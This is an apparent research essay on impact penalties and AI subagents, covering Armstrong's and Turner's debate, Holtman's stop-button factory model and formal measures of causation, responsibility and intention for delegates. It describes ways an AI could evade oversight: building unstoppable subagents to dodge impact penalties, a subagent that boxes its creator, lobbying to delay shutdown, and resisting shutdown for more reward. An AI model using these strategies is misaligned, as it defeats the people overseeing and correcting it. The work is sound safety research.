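Perhaps a designer can penalise the building of subagents without recognising them. Krakovna suggested an auxiliary goal of reaching any state except the one before the subagent exists. In a world where nothing else moves, an idle creator soon leaves that state if it has a subagent and never leaves it otherwise. The two rollouts differ, so the creator incurs a penalty. In *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that this requires identifying subagents in general, which he called "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspected was impossible to solve.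 Krakovna answered that the designer has to recognise only the starting state.

She is right about what the test requires, but it works only when nothing else is changing the world. If people or other machines are moving about, both rollouts leave the starting state immediately and the difference between them disappears. With only this one goal, the penalty would also be much the same for a subagent that moves a pencil as for one that empties a server, so the designer would need more goals to tell them apart.

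### Treating the creator and its subagents as one agent

A group penalty defines *V* as the best that the creator and its subagents could achieve if they all pursued the auxiliary goal together. With a subagent next to the red button, the group's *V* is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.47, whether or not the subagent obeys the creator. The creator therefore no longer gains by giving up command of the subagent.

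Treating the creator and the cleaner as a group also fixes the stepwise baseline, provided that "doing nothing" means that every member does nothing. At each step, the designer compares the server after the cleaner's latest deletion with how it would be if the creator and the cleaner had both paused. The creator is then penalized for every lost record, as it would be under full inaction, and prefers the careful cleaner. A cleaning program can pause safely because the files stay as they are, but some things can't. A drone falls if it stops its motors, and a rolling boulder can't stop itself.

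The designer must also know who belongs to the group. One possible test is whether the agent commands the subagent. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) uses a model in which a single action includes every command the agent could send at that moment to any actuator or subagent. Naiff and Goel likewise count a controlled subagent's actions as part of the agent's own. But ordinary penalties already count obedient subagents, and this test leaves out the ones that take no orders.

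The other obvious test is origin. The group would include whatever the creator built and whatever those things built in turn. The designer then needs a record of who built what, a rule for delegates that several agents built together, and a point at which a delegate leaves the group. A comment under *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Whether the parents should answer for it depends on many things, including Carl's age. The same difficulty arises with a subagent that has spent years working under someone else's orders, and an age cutoff would not resolve it.

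### Persuaded people and helpful agents

An agent can get something done by persuading a person to do it, without building anything. Naiff and Goel therefore regard the subagent problem as a symptom of a more general one. The penalty can miss that person's actions for the same reasons it misses those of a subagent that takes no orders.

Holtman's model makes no fundamental distinction between a machine that the agent controls with digital commands and a human it controls by sending messages over the internet. This makes sense in a model meant to include everything the agent can bring about, but a group penalty that did the same would penalize the agent for what people are able to do, and so give it a reason to limit them.

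Presumably the designer wants to include people whom the agent has manipulated but not those it has only informed. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, thinks it is infeasible to define a direct measure of unwanted manipulation that has no loopholes. A camera system might detect a robot holding back someone walking towards the agent's controls, but no sensor can give a clear signal that the agent has manipulated someone.

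Even without deceit, the boundary can be hard to draw. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman imagines an agent that makes petrol cars and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for it. If the agent is ordered to stop making petrol cars, it will probably stop the subsidy. It is less clear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point, so that an order to stop would apply to the parts of the world the agent owns. However, a creator could get round that rule by giving its delegate away.

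Agents can also ask favours of agents they didn't build. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment with language-model agents in which some favours were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain in safety came from less cooperation. Feedback that traced broken software tests to the exact code responsible seemed to work differently, by letting agents keep granting favours but choose safer ways to carry them out. The experiment is closer to delegation than the older gridworlds are, but its agents could all act for themselves from the start, so it doesn't test whether a creator would build a delegate to avoid a penalty.

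Recent research on side effects has mostly addressed questions other than Armstrong's. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating a model, not when training it. An evaluation may show that a delegate does harm, but by itself it doesn't give the creator a reason to build a different one.

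### Requiring a stop button

A designer who can't measure a subagent's power may still be able to require that people can switch it off. Earlier research on shutdown proposed that an agent should build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. Holtman tested several agent designs against this requirement in a simulated car factory.

At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can give up one car's worth of production to lobby for a delay. It can also build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. One version of the subagent obeys a stop signal and the other never stops. Both take the same resources to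 build.

The agents differ in how Holtman corrects their rewards. When people press the button, full compensation gives the agent a reward equal to the value it could have expected without the press, minus the value it can expect now. The agent therefore does equally well either way and has no reason to lobby for or against a press. One agent also has a safeguard that subtracts 10,000 points if it would be unable to earn at least 5 points after a press.

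| Agent | Attitude to the unstoppable line | Lobbies for delay |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No correction | Avoids it | Yes |
| Full compensation | Indifferent | No |
| Full compensation and safeguard | Avoids it | No |
| 90% of the compensation | Avoids it | A little |

The uncorrected agent avoids the unstoppable line because it takes later losses into account. After the press, that line would lose 20 points a step, while the main line could earn at most 10. Full compensation cancels everything that follows the press, including those losses, so the agent becomes indifferent to which subagent it builds. The safeguard removes this indifference. Giving the agent only 90% of the compensation has a similar effect, because the agent then bears a tenth of the loss, but it also gives the agent a slight incentive to lobby for a delay.

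Even the agent with the safeguard sends the stop signal only after the button press. The signal takes one step to arrive, and during that step the subagent makes ten more unwanted cars, for a loss of 20 points.

The safeguard depends on what the reward function counts. Suppose the second line makes petrol engines instead of whole cars. The penalty after the button press applies only to finished cars, so none of the agents has a reason to make that line stoppable. A general rule against unstoppable subagents would cover this case, but it would need definitions of "stopped" and "subagent originally created by the agent" with as few loopholes as possible. Holtman also suggests arranging the market so that components with stop functions are always cheaper.

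For his proofs, however, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents anyway, because they don't know what they will need later. That is plausible for an ordinary reward maximiser, but less so for an agent under attainable utility preservation, which may reduce its penalty by giving up control. In his second 2020 paper, he still lists subagents without a stop button as a concern.

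People outside the arrangement between an AI and its subagent must also be able to stop the subagent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* ends with what Armstrong calls the ultimate subagent, which keeps its creator in a box and promises to obey orders that the creator will never give. The promise can keep the creator's measured power at a level that avoids the penalty, while the subagent becomes as powerful as it likes. Requiring subagents to obey their creator would not rule this out.

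An outside stop button can limit the harm a subagent does, but it doesn't add that harm to the creator's penalty. If someone notices after ten deletions that the second cleaner is destroying needed records, they can stop it and save the other 30, but under the stepwise baseline the idle creator's penalty is still zero. Making an agent stoppable may also reduce its performance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines agents trained to be neutral about how long they run, which gives them less reason to resist shutdown. In its gridworld example, an ordinary agent presses a button to gain time and collects more coins than the neutral agent. Adding enough coins that only a longer run can reach makes this gap arbitrarily large.

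A designer can combine a stop button with a penalty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference, access to the off-switch, truthfulness and low impact ahead of task reward, with low impact defined by an extension of attainable utility preservation. The strict ranking prevents the agent from giving up a little safety for more task reward, but it makes the accuracy of the impact measure more important. If the measure assigned no impact to building a subagent, the penalty would give the agent no reason to avoid building one.

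### Turner's reply

Turner doubts that a penalty needs to settle who is responsible for what. In the discussion of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the reader who had described Alice, Bob and Carl concluded that robust penalties would have to depend on details of the environment. Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures already scale to complex environments and that responsibility is "a red herring in impact measurement".

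He conjectures that agents with the wrong goals would cause catastrophes by seeking power at our expense, because power helps with almost any goal. If he is right, a penalty that removes the gain from acquiring power also removes the reason for catastrophe, and the designer doesn't have to trace the agent's effects. If an agent's step to the north somehow led to a tornado far away, the penalty could depend only on whether the step had made the agent more powerful.

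Subagents threaten this argument because they allow a creator to gain power that the auxiliary goals don't register. Turner's answer was to use the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal. A creator builds a subagent because it expects to earn more with its help, and this should show up in how much task reward it can expect. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty becomes

max(0, *V*ₜₐₛₖ after acting − *V*ₜₐₛₖ after waiting one step)

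where *V*ₜₐₛₖ is the most task reward the agent can expect from then on. To keep the penalty at zero, Turner argued, a subagent would have to hold down the very thing its creator wants to increase.

Armstrong replied that the creator can do this with a delay of only one turn. Suppose building the subagent is close to the best way to earn the task reward, and the creator is one turn from finishing it. The creator programs the subagent to start work at once if it is finished a turn late, but to hold the creator back for one turn before starting work if it is finished on time. Say the work takes nine turns and earns one point. If the creator finishes on time, the point arrives after one turn of building, one of restraint and nine of work. If the creator waits first, it arrives after one turn of waiting, one of building and nine of work. Both take 11 turns, so acting gives the creator no advantage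 over waiting and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the creator waits forever, which never incurs a penalty.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can undermine the penalty by restricting its own future actions. The problem had survived several redesigns, which he took as weak evidence that it was hard. His version also fails to penalise the agent for breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the task, because the vase doesn't affect *V*ₜₐₛₖ. Turner has since criticised the premise that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. In his later view, rewards shape what a model learns during training, so it is uncertain whether a trained agent would try to minimise its penalty.

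Armstrong's construction defeats the formula, but not necessarily the idea behind it. A true measure of the creator's power might count a subagent built to serve the creator. But to calculate that measure, the designer would have to decide when a subagent's power belongs to its creator. Turner doesn't have to decide whether an AI is responsible for distant tornadoes, but he still has to answer much the same question about subagents.

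## How much an agent caused through a chain of delegates

To decide what should count against a creator, we need to know what it caused. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the careless cleaner destroys 40 needed records that would have survived if the creator had never launched it, then by this test both the launch and the cleaner's deletions caused the loss. A longer chain of delegates therefore doesn't reduce what its first member caused, as long as every link was necessary.

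The but-for test fails when something else was about to do the same harm. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was equally good, so the bottle would have broken without her. The test therefore implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, which is plainly wrong. Delegates make such cases more likely because a creator can easily launch more of them than the job needs.

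### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, repaired the test with structural causal models. Roughly, they allow us to hold some facts fixed, or even change them, before asking whether the outcome depended on the act. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified this. In his version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

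1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that if we hold those facts as they actually were and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a cigarette and sneezing could together count as the cause of a fire.

Suzy's rock broke the bottle first, so Billy's rock never hit it. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle whatever else we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

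The two earlier versions of the definition also let us change facts, for example by supposing that Billy didn't throw, so they need an extra condition to exclude irrelevant events. The versions differ when each of two events was enough to produce the outcome. If lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire that either could have started alone, each is a cause under the earlier versions, but under the 2015 version each is only part of a cause, which is the pair. Halpern proved that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, so a creator's launch is a cause under all of them if it was necessary for the outcome.

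The verdict also depends on the model. If the model records who threw but not whose rock hit, it doesn't distinguish Suzy from Billy. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this a strength, because it turns an argument about causes into an argument about which model better describes the world. If two cleaners worked on the same server, the model would have to record which one reached each file first.

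### Degree of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, and Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a measure with degrees. They used the original definition, which allows changed facts, and counted the changes:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on the agent's act. An act that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner scores 1. Those six scores add up to 6, so the scores are not shares of a whole.

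Suppose a creator launches ten careless cleaners on one server. All ten target the same 40 records, and any one cleaner would have been enough to destroy them. For the loss to depend on one particular cleaner, the other nine would have to be idle, so *k* is 9 and each cleaner scores 1/10. More cleaners would lower that score, but the creator scores 1 however many it launches, because without the launch no cleaner runs and the records survive.

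Both scores depend on how we set up the model. If the launch is itself a variable, we can idle the other nine cleaners with a single change, by cancelling the launch and supposing that the cleaner we are scoring somehow runs anyway. Then *k* is 1 and the cleaner's score rises to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern allow a modeller to exclude unreasonable suppositions, and it seems unreasonable to suppose that a cleaner runs without a launch. Excluding that supposition brings the score back to 1/10. The creator's score of 1 assumes that it launched all ten cleaners with one act. If it used ten separate commands, each command scores only 1/10, because the formula scores each act separately and doesn't add up the scores of one agent's acts. A designer who uses this measure should treat everything the creator chose to launch as a single choice.

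Suppose two creators, working separately, each launch a careless cleaner on the same server, and the cleaners reach the records at the same moment. Either cleaner alone would have destroyed all 40 records. The loss would depend on one creator's launch only if the other had held back, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. But a penalty that compares what happened with what would have happened had the creator done nothing is zero for both, because the other cleaner would have destroyed the records anyway.

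The designer could multiply the penalty for the loss by each creator's responsibility score. At 0.1 points per record, the full penalty is 4 points, so each creator would lose 2 and keep 8 of its 10 points. Using the careful cleaner also earns 8 points, so the creators would have no preference between the careful and careless cleaners. With three such creators, each would lose only 1.33 points and would prefer the careless cleaner again. A designer who expects many creators should instead deduct the full 4 points from every creator with a score above zero. This overcounts the loss, which is acceptable in a penalty.

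If one creator's cleaner deletes the records before the other's reaches them, the creators are in the same position as Suzy and Billy. The slower creator scores 0. The faster one scores 1 if we allow the possibility that the slower cleaner finds the records and leaves them alone, and 1/2 if we exclude that possibility as unreasonable. This is an odd basis for a penalty, since the two creators made the same choice and differ only in their cleaners' speed. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame, which averages the score over what an agent thought might happen, would treat the creators alike if each thought either cleaner was equally likely to get there first.

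Unequal contributions create another difficulty. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under his 2015 definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the earlier definitions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger could have dumped certain amounts between zero and 100 kilograms, but not if its only options were 100 kilograms and none. So one agent's responsibility can depend on options another agent didn't use. Halpern notes that the law would typically call the smaller company a contributing cause, and suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame may handle such cases better.

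Some evidence suggests that the measure matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their answers more accurately than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count had been. The score can be slow to calculate, though. Even deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, so no known method is fast in every case, and the problem is harder still under the original definition.

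### Effects that go through the delegate

A creator can contribute to a loss in more than one way. Suppose launching the careless cleaner also switches off a backup that would have restored half of the records the cleaner deletes. The launch causes the loss of 40 records in all, and we may want to know how much of that loss came through the cleaner.

Path-specific effects, an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, answer this by letting the creator's act influence some parts of the model and not others. To isolate the path through the cleaner, we calculate the cleaner's behaviour as if the creator had acted and the backup's as if it had not. There are four combinations:

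| Cleaner | Backup | Records lost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| As if no launch | As if no launch | 0 |
| As if launched | As if no launch | 20 |
| As if no launch | As if launched | 0 |
| As if launched | As if launched | 40 |

The effect through the cleaner alone is 20 lost records, and the effect through the backup alone is zero. The other 20 are lost only because the two paths combined, so they can't be assigned to either one. Blocking the cleaner's path, however, would save all 40. If a rule counts delegated and direct harm differently against the creator, it must specify which of these measures it uses. If a rule counts both equally, it needs only the total.

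### Agents that respond to one another

When several agents act in turn, the causal paths are hard to separate because each agent reacts to what the others have done. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Agent-Specific Effects*, using a simulated hospital where an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation would probably have prevented it. That recommendation might have saved the patient by being a better treatment, or only by prompting the clinician to override it.

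Blocking paths one by one gives poor answers here, because if we hold the AI's later recommendations as they were, the clinician in the model reacts to those instead of the ones the AI would have made. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore compare three runs of events. In the first, the alternative action is taken and everyone responds naturally to it. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the original action stands, the agents of interest act as they did in the first run, and everyone else acts as they did in the second. The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third run and the second.

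The test covered 9,197 alternative actions, each of which would have raised the patient's chance of survival by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this group had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. This effect fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. A path-specific measure stayed above zero even then, which makes no sense because the clinician did nothing.

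The method requires an assumption about how chance works, because the same observed behaviour can fit several models with different predictions about what would have happened otherwise. A wrong assumption could cause large errors on a simpler task in which six agents moved through a graph. The hospital results showed the same pattern under five other randomly chosen versions of the assumption.

Agent-specific effects don't generally add up to the agents' joint effect. A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), found that the separate effects through the AI and the clinician could differ from their joint effect by as much as 95%. The paper divides the joint effect using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Agents are added to a group one at a time, and each agent's share is the change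 in the effect when it joins, averaged over every possible order. These shares always add up to the joint effect.

When a creator has ten redundant cleaners, only the first cleaner to join the group makes a difference. Each cleaner is first in a tenth of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 4 of the 40 records. That matches its responsibility score of 1/10, but the two measures differ when every delegate is necessary. If one cleaner must unlock the files before another can delete them, both have a responsibility score of 1, while the Shapley value gives each a share of 20 records. The Shapley value is therefore better for setting compensation.

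Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested a setup close to delegation, in which a language model, the planner, instructed two robots that fetched and delivered objects on a grid. In one experiment, the researchers forced a robot to disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one. In another, they changed the planner's instruction to ask for the green object. The total effect on the reward was the same in both, but when they changed the instruction, the method attributed the whole effect to the robot's response. When they changed the robot's act, the planner's share was zero because it couldn't move anything itself, even though it had reacted by sending the robot to a different destination.

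These shares describe the route an effect took. They would be a bad basis for deciding what to count against a creator, because a creator that only gives orders would have a share of zero in everything its delegates did. A designer can instead count the total effect of the creator's instruction or launch against the creator, and use the shares to find which delegates transmitted that effect.

The exact calculation requires finding an effect for every possible group of agents. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 form more than a million. Approximations need far fewer. Finding each effect requires rerunning the agents many times, and in the grid experiment the language model took up more than 90% of the computing time for each rerun.

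Reruns are hard to avoid because watching an agent doesn't reveal what it would have done otherwise. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) used a simulator that could rewind a run, change one thing and continue. One of their agents went left 99.6% of the time when its reward happened to be on the left, but only about 54% of the time when they placed the reward there themselves. The agent had been following the type of floor, which normally matched the reward's position.

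### Whether a free choice breaks the chain

All of these measures treat a subagent's choice like any other event in the causal chain. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré instead argued that a later voluntary act by another person usually breaks the causal connection between the original act and the harm. In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. Just as it is about to go out, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. On their account, the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, although it would not have happened without the cigarette. If a breeze had fanned the flames instead, the smoker would have caused the forest fire.

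Hart and Honoré called an act voluntary if it was free, deliberate and informed. An act done by mistake, under threat or in an emergency does not usually break the causal chain, and neither does the act of a young child. Someone can also be liable for another person's fully voluntary act if they had a duty to guard against it. In 1948, an English court held a decorator liable after he left a client's house unlocked and a thief walked in. Someone who persuades or orders another person to do harm can also be responsible for it, because they gave that person a reason to act.

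One reply is that no current AI system makes free choices in the relevant sense, so a subagent can never break the causal chain. Yao (2026) holds in *Acting with AI* that current systems lack the kind of commitments people make when they act together. But a rule based on this reply would count subagents' actions less against their creator as the subagents became more like people, which would give creators a reason to build them that way.

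A better reply is that the smoker had no part in forming the aims of the stranger with the petrol, whereas a creator may have selected its subagent's aims. If it did, the subagent's choice is more like a breeze the smoker had arranged than like the stranger's choice. In a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a goddess assembles a zygote in a particular way because she knows that the man it becomes will do a certain thing thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether the man acts freely, but we can hold the goddess responsible either way, because two agents can both be fully responsible for the same event.

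The argument is weaker when the creator knew little about what it was making. Parents also shape a person who will make choices, and we don't usually hold them responsible for what their adult children do. But parents can't choose a child based on how it would behave, whereas a creator can often test several versions of a subagent before launching one. The more control the creator has over the design, the less the comparison with parents helps its case.

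According to Yao, California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the defendants. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He launched the agent but hadn't built it, so the argument from design applies more naturally to its developer.

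We can use three variants of the careless cleaner to compare Hart and Honoré's rule with a design test. In the design test, we check whether the records would have survived if the creator had chosen another available version, such as the cleaner that asks first.

| Why the cleaner deleted the records | Does a voluntary act break the chain? | Would another design have saved them? |
| :- | :- | :- |
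| It mistook them for junk | No, because the act was not informed | Yes |
| It knew people needed them but wanted to finish sooner | Yes, if its choice was free and no exception applies | Yes |
| A new owner had retrained it to delete everything | Yes, because of the new owner's act | No |

The two tests give different results only for the cleaner that knew what it was doing. Hart and Honoré's rule may excuse its creator, even though the creator built a worse subagent than one that makes honest mistakes. Their exceptions could remove much of this difference, because a creator that rewards speed above everything else has given its cleaner a reason to delete the records, and a court might also find that the creator had a duty to guard against this. The design test holds the creator responsible without either exception.

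For the retrained cleaner, the design test also gives a narrower answer than the but-for test. The launch is still a but-for cause of the loss, because the cleaner would not have existed without it. But the retraining would have removed the habit of asking first from any version the creator might have built, so building in that habit would not have prevented the loss. Varying the design therefore seems a better test than varying the launch, at least for a subagent that has since come under someone else's control.

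The design test also applies to the company that trained the creator. Different training might have produced an AI that builds only careful cleaners. If so, the company's choice and the creator's choice each have a responsibility score of 1 for the same 40 records. This is not a problem for a penalty, but a court that has to divide the cost between the company and the creator needs another rule.

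## How to test what a delegate was built for

The design test shows whether a creator could have saved the 40 records by building something else, but not why it built what it did. A creator may build the careless cleaner to save time or to get rid of the records. The cleaner and the loss are the same in both cases, yet most people would judge the creator more harshly if it wanted the records gone. Courts also look at purpose when they decide whether an owner should be liable for a company's debts.

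There is no agreed formal definition of purpose. In a textbook cited by *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". But two of the more workable proposals, one for recognising agents and one for recognising intentions, rely on the same test of whether the choice would have been different if its effect had been different.

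### Recognising agents by how they adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe to show that a good result doesn't prove a goal. The rock stops the water as well as a valve would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does fit the definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

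Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The best choice changes when either number changes:

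| Chance of not slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each one a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the others. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of not slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. If we carry the mouse to the left-hand square in one trial, we change only an ordinary variable and learn nothing about the mouse's goals. If we put the cheese mostly on the left over enough trials for the mouse to learn this, we change a mechanism variable. If the mouse's rule for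 choosing then changes in response, we have evidence that its choices were aimed at a goal.

The same method separates means from ends. Suppose we hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese counts as an end because the mouse's response to it doesn't depend on anything the cheese leads to.

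A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They take the same view of a policy learned by trial and error and then frozen, because training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the frozen policy generally can't adapt.

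Any purpose behind a hard-wired delegate's actions comes from its creator's decision to build it. Suppose deleting files on the storage server stopped freeing any space. A cleaner that follows a fixed script would keep deleting, but if its creator had known, it would have built something else or nothing. A cleaner that keeps learning from its results would eventually stop deleting without being rebuilt, so it has some goal-directedness of its own, although its creator may have chosen the goal.

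Subagents built from language models fall between these cases. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns Kenton and colleagues' definition into a scale. A thermostat, which doesn't adapt, is at the bottom. A language model adapts to what it reads during a conversation, but its parameters stay fixed. Some robotic grippers update their parameters after a failed grasp, and people can change their whole way of learning. So a language-model cleaner may stop deleting if it reads an error message showing that no space is being freed, but it may carry on if nothing it reads reveals the problem.

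The adaptation test answers part of Armstrong's boulder objection, that a boulder and a robot wired to go straight ahead are equally unable to turn. The test classifies both as tools whose purpose comes from the creator, which would have aimed them elsewhere if the button had been elsewhere, so it doesn't depend on what the boulder "could have done". However, the test doesn't produce the number for the delegate's power that a penalty needs. It also classifies a frozen policy as a tool even if that policy can steer round obstacles, talk to people and press any button on the grid. Penalizing creators only for delegates that adapt would therefore give them a reason to freeze each one before launch.

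Even who counts as making decisions depends on which variables go into the model. Kenton and colleagues show that if the model leaves out a decision, their method instead labels the variables that directly depend on it as decisions. A model of the storage server that begins at launch leaves out the creator's choice of design, so it can make a scripted cleaner appear to decide for itself. This alone is reason enough for an investigator to include the building stage.

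The method also has trouble counting agents that share a goal. In a model of a robot helping a person, where both have the same goal, it attributes all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to be fixed. A creator and a subagent built to share its goal might fairly be described as a single agent, but a rule based on this method would also count the person and the helpful robot as one.

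### Blameworthiness and intention

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) distinguish how much an agent's choice made a bad outcome more likely from whether the agent acted in order to bring it about.

For blameworthiness, they compare the action *a* with each alternative *a*′. The starting point is the difference in probability:

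δ = max(0, *P*(outcome if *a*) − *P*(outcome if *a*′))

The score falls if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness relative to *a*′ = δ × (*N* − extra cost of *a*′) / *N*

The extra cost is zero if *a*′ cost no more than *a*. *N* is any number greater than the highest cost, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight. Cost matters because we don't usually blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life. The agent's overall score is its highest score against any alternative.

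On the storage server, the careless cleaner is certain to lose the records, while the careful cleaner and building nothing would lose none, so δ is 1 in both comparisons. If cost is measured in forgone points, the careful cleaner forgoes 2 more than the careless one, and building nothing forgoes 10 more. With *N* = 20, the creator scores 0.9 against the careful cleaner and 0.5 against building nothing. Its degree of blameworthiness is the higher of the two, 0.9. Unlike the degree of responsibility, the degree of blameworthiness depends only on what was likely beforehand, so luck doesn't change it.

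It shares one weakness with other measures that assess agents one at a time. If each of many fishermen expects the rest to overfish, holding back would hardly improve the chances of saving the stock, so each may score much less than an equal share of the blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the fishermen as a single agent and then dividing the blame among them. The group's score would be close to 1. Ten creators whose cleaners threaten the same server would need to be scored the same way.

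Their account of intention starts from the test that an agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. For example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 to Louis, while Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not plant the bomb if it had no effect on Rufus, but he would still plant it if it had no effect on Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

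Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis. If either Rufus or Sibella were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death, which is absurd. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if all of them were settled in advance. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intends both. In the original story it contains only Rufus's death.

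The answer depends on which alternative we compare the act with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if his alternative was no job, but only to impress her if it was another job with the same pay. Similarly, a creator builds the careless cleaner rather than nothing because it wants the server emptied. It builds the careless cleaner rather than the careful one, which would also empty the server, because it wants the 2 extra points. An investigator who wants to know why a creator chose a particular delegate should therefore compare it with the other delegates the creator could have built.

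### The user who fell asleep

An agent can act in order to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung acts in order to affect whether the patient survives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the intended result be the best one the agent thought possible.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this addition fails. A recommender system earns reward when its user watches what it shows. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system a high reward whatever it recommends. Because this is the best possible result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies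 that the system intends the viewing that happens while the user is asleep, which it can't influence, but not the viewing it brings about with addictive content.

Ward and colleagues drop the reference to the best result and ask about particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. The agent intentionally caused a set of outcomes if

expected reward from π ≤ expected reward from π̂, with those outcomes fixed as π would have produced them

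and if no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the inequality. While the user is awake, the system intends the viewing, because if the user were going to watch anyway, it could show anything. The nights when the user falls asleep drop out, since fixing the viewing on those nights changes nothing.

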